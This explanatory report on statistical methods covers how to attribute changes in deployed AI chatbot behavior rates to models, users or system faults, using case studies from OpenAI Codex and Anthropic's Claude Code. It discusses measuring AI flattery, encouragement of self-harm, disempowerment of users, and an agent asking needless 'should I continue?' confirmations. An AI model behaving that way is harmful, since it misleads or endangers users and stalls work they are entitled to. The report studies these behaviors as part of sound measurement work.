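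Randomization makes the groups alike at the start, but people may then leave one group faster than the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 people who send one message a day, and 100 of them confide in the chatbot. Both models show a behavior in 8% of replies to those 100 and 1% of replies to everyone else, for an overall rate of 1.7%. If the new model is slower and half of the confiding users leave, the rate in its group falls to 1.4%, even though both models still answer every message the same way. The people who left may encounter the same behavior in a competitor's product. The developer should report how many people stayed in each group along with the rates.

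If the service lets people choose a model, some members of the old-model group will select the new one. The developer should still compare people by assigned group, because comparing them by the model they used would reintroduce self-selection. But if a fifth of the old-model group's replies come from the new model, the measured difference shrinks by about a fifth.

Users also influence one another. If tips for prompting the new model spread online and people on the old model copy them, both groups adapt and comparing them misses part of the effect. Bottou and colleagues warn that what they call the isolation assumption, that one trial does not affect another, holds only up to a point. In their case, several advertisers compete in every auction, and they think it is probably impossible to randomize users and advertisers at once. A chatbot developer can assign whole companies or schools to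 one model, but then has far fewer independent units.

Detecting changes in rare behaviors requires very large groups. Because the groups receive different messages, detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 takes about 940,000 replies per group, as it did with separate sets of prompts. Replies to the same person also tend to resemble each other, which increases the number needed. If each person receives 50 replies and the correlation between any two of those replies is 0.02, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The developer then needs about 1.9 million replies from 37,000 people in each group.

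If the new model does halve the rate, keeping 37,000 people on the old one for that test would cause about 47 additional cases. This may be acceptable if the behavior is asking for needless confirmation, but it is hard to defend if the behavior is encouraging self-harm. The developer can agree in advance on a result that would end the test. It can also give urgent safety fixes to both groups, although the comparison group then no longer has exactly the old system. The new model can also be the worse one, as with the GPT-4o update, which puts the people who receive it at greater risk.

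A rollout among existing users also can't measure the behavior of people the new model will attract. Suppose the new model lowers the rate among existing users from 2.0% to 1.8%, and newcomers with a rate of 4% then make up a quarter of traffic. The service's overall rate rises to 2.35%, even though the rollout correctly showed an improvement among existing users. Randomizing new accounts after the launch covers some of these people, but those who came for the new model and got the old one may leave immediately.

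### Releasing to one group before another

Developers often release a model in stages without randomizing, for example to paying customers first or to one country at a time. Difference-in-differences uses the group that is still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the release:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the early group's rates before and after its release, and B₀ and B₁ are the waiting group's rates at the same two times. Suppose paying users get a new model in March while free users keep the old one:

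| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Free users | 3.0% | 3.4% | +0.4 |

The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 points. The groups don't need to start at the same rate, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between them. But the method assumes that without the new model, paying users' rate would also have risen by 0.4 points. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

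Comparing users who received the new model with users who didn't can fail if an outside event affects one group more than the other. For example, if the developer released a model to American users in mid-April and used other countries as the comparison, the release would coincide with the American surge in tax questions. The developer can check whether the two groups' statistics moved together in earlier months, but this can't prove that they would have done so in the month of the release if there had been no release.

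The answer also depends on whether the groups would have changed by the same number of points or by the same factor. Free users' rate rose by a factor of 3.4 / 3.0 = 1.13. If paying users' rate would have risen by that factor, it would have reached 2.27%, and the model's effect would be +0.33 points instead of +0.2. We can't tell from these two months of data which assumption is right.

In a rollout with more than two stages, only groups that still have the old model are a safe comparison for a group that has just received the new one. Groups that received it earlier may still be adapting, which distorts the comparison. Suppose group A gets the model a month before group B, and both adapt as in the earlier table. In B's first month, the model raises B's rate by 0.17 points, while A's rate rises by another 0.21 points as its users continue to adapt. Subtracting A's change from B's gives −0.04,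 so a real increase looks like a slight fall. Randomizing the order of release also makes the parallel-trends assumption much easier to defend.

### The same people before and after

If everyone has already moved to the new model, the developer can still follow a fixed panel of users. It calculates each person's rate before and after the launch and averages the changes. Newcomers and stable differences between people, such as occupation, can't affect this average.

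In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison on the company's staff. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so new hires can't account for the rise. But employees also gained experience over the period, and some may have adopted a tool because a busy project was about to begin.

A chatbot panel has the same weakness, because its results still include the effects of what people learn and how their needs change. It also overrepresents people who stay, as Lin's sample of Midjourney users did. If a new model drives away the people it serves worst, they have no "after" rate and drop out of the average. The panel can then show an improvement based only on the users who remain.

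A developer without a panel can compare long-standing and new users over the same period. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from February 5 to 12. It used Claude itself to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

| Comparison | Long-standing users' advantage in success rate |
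|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
| Within the same narrow task | About 3 points |
| Also allowing for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

Choice of task therefore explains only part of the advantage. People may learn to choose tasks that suit Claude, so the smaller figures could leave out some real learning. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison can't rule out that early users differed from later ones or that unsuccessful users left.

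Departures alone could produce the whole 5 points. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%, and nobody improves. If two thirds of the less successful half leave within six months, the average among those who remain is 75%. A panel would avoid this mistake, because each remaining person's success rate would be the same at both times.

### Experience, period and cohort

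Following several groups of users over a long time doesn't fully solve the problem. A user's rate may depend on experience with the service, on the period (which includes the model in use at the time), and on the cohort, meaning the people who joined at about the same time. These are linked by an exact equation:

time since joining = today's date − joining date

A user's experience is the time between the date they joined and the date of the conversation, so we can't vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Anthropic's February sample covers a single week, so everyone in it with a year's experience had joined about a year earlier. The newest users used 44% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year before. Either experience or a change in who joined could explain the difference.

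More dates don't remove the ambiguity. Here are imaginary flattery rates for three cohorts:

| Joined in | Rate in quarter 1 | Rate in quarter 2 | Rate in quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Quarter 2 | | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Quarter 3 | | | 2.2% |

All of these explanations fit every number in the table exactly:

| Explanation | Each quarter of experience | Each later period | Each later cohort |
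|---|---|---|---|
| Users change with practice | +0.2 points | 0 | +0.1 |
| Models get worse | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Some of both | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

We can add any number k to the experience and cohort effects and subtract it from the period effect without changing any prediction. Collecting more conversations makes the rates more precise, but it therefore can't show which explanation is right.

The developer therefore needs a further assumption, which might be that experience stops mattering after a while. This is plausible for phrasing, since the users in Zhu and colleagues' study settled into theirs quickly. If experience has no effect after the first quarter, the rise from 2.2% to 2.4% among the longest-standing users must come from the period. But people may keep learning what to ask, or come to trust the chatbot more, long after their phrasing has settled.

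Another option is to measure experience in sessions instead of months. Two people who joined on the same day can then have different amounts of experience, which breaks the exact equation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic data on Claude Code, that new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users do so more often. But heavy users may have differed from light users from the start. The article also suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed to a steady rise in the agent's autonomy, so the effects of experience and period are still not separated.

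Sudden changes are easier to interpret than gradual ones. Users gain only one day of experience overnight, so if every cohort's rate jumps by half a point on the day of a release, neither experience nor joining date can explain it. News about the release could, so to rule that out, the developer can randomly keep part of each cohort on the old model. People who joined at the same time then use different models on the same date, after the same news.

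## What can be attributed in published trends

A published trend compares periods in which several things changed at once. How much readers can learn about the model from it depends on what the developer held fixed and how much the same rate varies when nothing new has launched.

### How far rates move under one model

Williams and colleagues compared how much each behavior's rate varied from week to week within the GPT-5 deployments with how much it changed from one deployment to the next. They excluded weeks with less than half the median sample size. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger.

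This doesn't prove that users typically move a rate more than a new model does, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments. Suppose a behavior runs at 20 cases per 100,000 replies for three weeks, then falls to 12 when OpenAI adds a line to the system prompt, with no change in users. The fall would appear in the weekly series as variation under one model, even though the new prompt caused it. An update could also hide a change in inputs by lowering the rate in the same week that riskier requests raised it.

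Chance also adds to the weekly movements. If a behavior produces 10 flagged replies in an average week and nothing real changes, the highest of seven weeks will typically be more than twice the lowest. Averages over whole deployments would be steadier because a deployment contains more replies than a single week.

The weekly series still shows how much a rate normally varies. If a rate often moves by a third between ordinary weeks, a move of a third at a launch is poor evidence about the new model. A much larger move is better evidence that something changed at the launch, but the model may not be the cause. For example, sexual content in live traffic rose by two thirds when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.2 produced less of it when both models were given the same conversations.

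To separate the causes of the weekly variation, OpenAI could run one fixed sample of conversations through each week's system prompt and settings, which would show how much changes to the system moved the rate. It could also measure the effect of changes in the inputs by running each week's conversations through one fixed system.

### Disempowerment in rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured trends in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They tracked moderate or severe disempowerment potential, "amplifying factors" such as a user's vulnerability or attachment to the chatbot, and signs of actual harm, such as regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote. All three became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though each stayed below 10% of interactions. Signs of actual harm declined at the end of the period.

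The researchers used one grader throughout, so a change of grader can't explain the rise. They also found that the six subjects with the highest rates all grew as a share of the sample, but the rates within those subjects rose too, so a shift between broad subjects can explain at most part of the rise. Standardizing by subject would show how much. The requests within a subject may also have changed, for instance if people discussing relationships became more distressed.

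The sample contains only conversations that people chose to rate, and their reasons for rating may have changed. Suppose people rate 600 conversations to complain about plain failures and 400 for other reasons. If none of the 600 and 5% of the 400 are disempowering, the overall rate is 20 / 1,000 = 2.0%. If a better model then halves the number of complaints, the rate rises to 20 / 700 = 2.9%, although the number of disempowering conversations is the same. This could happen within every subject, so the check on subjects doesn't rule it out. Flagged conversations also received a thumbs-up more often than average, so anything that encouraged satisfied users to rate more often could have raised the measured rate.

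The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues argue that the release alone can't fully explain it, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping. They also consider that users may have become more comfortable disclosing vulnerability, or that more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings. They think it less likely that people in general became more vulnerable. They conclude that several mechanisms probably contributed, and that the data don't support attributing the increase to any particular model version.

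That caution is justified, though the gradual rise is weaker evidence against the models being the cause than it may seem. Several models can be in use at once. In the researchers' separate sample of ordinary traffic from December 2025, about 60% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rest used other models. If people moved to Sonnet 4 over several months, a difference between models would raise the average gradually, not suddenly.

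The labels describe users as well as replies. For example, severe vulnerability includes a user in acute crisis, and severe "action distortion potential" means that the user outsources many decisions. Replacing Claude's next reply can't change what someone has already disclosed. The growth in vulnerability therefore suggests a change in the inputs or in who leaves ratings, although a warmer model could have encouraged people to disclose more.

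Three further comparisons would narrow the possibilities:

- Anthropic could split each month's ratings by model. If the rate rose equally for every model, including those already in use before June, a new model's replies would be an unlikely cause.
- It could have the models from before and after the release answer the same rated conversations from early and late 2025. This would isolate the immediate difference between the models, but not any gradual effect on users.
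- It could grade random samples of ordinary traffic at regular intervals. The researchers already have one week of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, and a comparable week a year later would show a trend unaffected by who leaves ratings.

### The Codex investigation

In the autumn of 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had worsened around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a decline. The team moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as the public, built a way to trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and assigned a group to test one hypothesis after another for a week.

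| What the team checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Performance on each type of hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which it removed |
| Each version of the Codex program from 0.40 onward | No decline on its tests |
| Two months of prompt changes, and web search | No contribution to a decline |
| The exact text reaching the model | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |
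| Replies that switched language mid-sentence | A bug affecting under 0.25% of sessions |
| Repeated compaction | Worse performance with each additional use in a session |

In compaction, the model summarizes a conversation that has nearly filled the amount of text it can handle, then continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and people were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. It attributed the complaints to smaller faults combined with changes in how people used Codex, some of which compaction had encouraged.

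Most of these tests held the tasks fixed and varied the system. They are good evidence against a large fault on similar tasks, but weak evidence about faults that appear only in unusual sessions. The evidence that usage changed is also incomplete. Turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady for several weeks, which is hard to reconcile with more sessions filling the context window. Tool descriptions may have taken up more of the window, or the growth in compaction may have come earlier. Compaction is also part of the deployed system, so any decline it causes is partly attributable to the system, even when users trigger it by working longer.

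Tibo gives no failure rate for August or October, so the total change is unknown and can't be divided among the causes. It would help to compare the failure rate before and after the complaints began in sessions with no compaction and few outside tools. If that rate had stayed the same while the overall rate rose, the growth in compaction and tool use would be the likely explanation. If it had risen too, the team would need to look for other causes, starting with the tasks.

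Later data show how quickly a coding agent's user base can change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), reports that from August 2025 to early June 2026, the number of non-developers grew 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organizational accounts. Most of this growth came after the October complaints, so it can't explain them. But it means that a Codex failure rate from mid-2026 would describe a very different group of users from one measured a year earlier.

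The growth figures may be too high. The note to the relevant chart indicates that Johnston and colleagues classified people by what they asked for in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. If so, people who used Codex in August 2025 but stopped before that period have no classification, and leaving them out would make the starting group too small.

Tasks also seem to have become harder. In May 2026, 25.6% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, and Johnston and colleagues report that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. A language model estimated these times, and OpenAI describes them as directional rather than exact.

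The share of users who make at least one long request can grow because people make more requests, even if the typical request doesn't change. Suppose that 1% of all requests are long. Someone who makes five requests has about a 5% chance of including a long one, while someone who makes 50 has about a 39% chance. To estimate the effect on a behavior rate, a developer needs the proportion of *requests* that are long, because that determines the input distribution.

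### When the system was at fault

Anthropic received similar complaints in August 2025 and reached a different conclusion. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three faults in the software and hardware that run Claude:

| Fault | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations |
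| Corrupted output | August 25 | Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code |
| Compiler bug | August 25 | The software that selects each next word sometimes dropped the most probable one |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. If an affected reply had been 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.16 points at first, which would be easy to miss, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

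Complaints could spread faster than expected from these shares of requests, because about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some of these users had much worse experiences than others, since a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there.

The evidence for system faults at Anthropic is much stronger than the evidence for changing use at OpenAI. Engineers found a mechanism for each fault and could date its start. The faults also affected some routes to the same models and not others. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the output corruption didn't affect outside platforms. A general change in what people ask would not normally differ by server type. The attribution is less certain for the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug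 on that model, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints surged on August 29, the team did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

Testing again failed to catch problems in advance with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic had tested the new limit on reply length for several weeks and seen no decline. It found a 3% drop on one test only after complaints, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was also hard to reproduce, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the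 public version.

A drop of that size is difficult to detect. If it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks completed, a developer would need about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it if each version gets different tasks, and fewer if both get the same ones. Anthropic's early checks in 2026 were clean even though the system was at fault. The Codex team's clean results are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and they don't rule out a modest fault.

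### Why Claude Code's longest turns grew longer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of Claude Code's turns, which is how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little. But the 99.9th percentile, exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

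Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause, because the increase was smooth across model releases, whereas greater capability should produce a jump at each launch. Its other suggested causes are growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

The smooth growth is evidence against a large, immediate effect of each new model on all users, but models could still have caused the growth in other ways. People may switch to a new model over several weeks. They may also need time to discover that it can handle longer tasks, in which case their growing trust is a delayed effect of the model. Several small improvements close together would also look smooth, especially on a chart of seven-day averages like Anthropic's.

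A figure for one turn in a thousand is also very sensitive to the mix of tasks. Suppose that ordinary turns last at most a few minutes, while a small share *s* of turns are ambitious ones whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then

m × ln(s / 0.001)

Two quite different changes would produce almost exactly the growth that Anthropic measured:

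| | Ambitious turns | Their average length | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.5% | 15 minutes | A few minutes at most | 24 minutes |
| Winter, more ambitious turns | 2% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Winter, longer ambitious turns | 0.5% | 28 minutes | A few minutes at most | 45 minutes |

In the second row, Claude spends no more time than before on any kind of task, but people bring more long tasks. In the third, the mix of tasks stays the same, but the long ones take more time. The median barely moves in either case. The 99th percentile would help distinguish them, because it rises only when ambitious turns become more common.

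The formula also shows how new users could lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Anthropic reports that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users sent as many turns as existing users but no ambitious ones, the share of ambitious turns would fall from 2% to 1%, and the 99.9th percentile would drop from 45 to 35 minutes even if existing users worked as before. Anthropic suggests such a change in the user base as one possible explanation, along with people returning from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

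Latent Space, an AI newsletter, interprets the same chart as showing a recovery when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A jump at that launch would match what Anthropic expected if the model were responsible. But Anthropic later explained that it launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with a high default reasoning effort, and that users complained the model sometimes thought for too long. That setting could have lengthened turns without making the agent more autonomous.

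Anthropic could test this with its own logs. It lowered the default effort on March 4, and most users kept the new default until Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Comparing turn lengths just before and after March 4 for people who used the same model throughout would show how much the effort setting affects turn length.

The evidence on how users' experience affects turn length is also mixed. Anthropic found that automatic approval becomes more common with experience, reaching more than 40% of sessions among people with 750 sessions, which should lengthen turns. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, which should shorten them.

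To separate the effect of users' experience from the effect of the model, Anthropic could follow a panel of users while they used the same model and the same version of the program. It could also give successive models an identical set of tasks and measure how long each one worked. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, which is fewer than two sessions per person on average. A panel would need many more sessions per person, from fewer people.

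### What outsiders can check

Users can analyze their own logs. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), the programmer benvanik had Claude analyze 6,852 files from the programmer's own Claude Code sessions between January 30 and April 1, 2026. At first, Claude read an average of 6.6 files for every edit, but from March 8 to March 23 it read only 2.0. The report attributes the drop to the model reasoning less before acting.

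Following one person removes any effect of new users, but that person's work can still change. In early March, benvanik went from at most three simultaneous sessions to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects. But the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, so the timing doesn't fit this expansion well. It doesn't fit the three faults Anthropic acknowledged either, since the first began on March 4. The release of Opus 4.6 in February is one possible cause. Another is that the work moved from exploring code, which requires a lot of reading, to changing it.

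Another of benvanik's measures is less reliable. A script for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" caught 173 after March 8 and none before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to such incidents and added each phrase after seeing it, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script didn't yet exist. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would show whether they occurred before March 8.

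The central claim, about reasoning, is harder to check. Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users, so benvanik estimated its length from another field in the logs. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting benvanik had identified hides the reasoning in the interface but doesn't reduce it. Outsiders can't verify this reply directly without seeing how much the model reasoned.

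Outsiders also lack a complete record of changes. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to the Claude Code program, but many changes happen on the company's servers. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes of the reported problems. The full explanation followed on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began. At OpenAI, Tibo describes removing more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a product on or off, and working to remove 80 more. Users can't tell which flags applied to a particular session.

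Model retirement also makes attribution harder. To test whether Sonnet 4 contributed to the disempowerment trend, an outside researcher would need the model it replaced, the system prompt and settings from that time, and a representative set of conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading prompts, so others can repeat part of the work, but repeating it exactly also requires Claude Opus 4.5, the model that applied those prompts.

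Developers could make their attributions easier to check without releasing private conversations. They could publish the monthly counts needed for standardization and a dated record of changes to prompts, settings and servers, so that outsiders could compare a change in a rate with what the developer did that week. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels and the sampling, which only an auditor with access to the logs could verify. Outsiders would also need access to old models to find out how the previous system would have answered today's requests.
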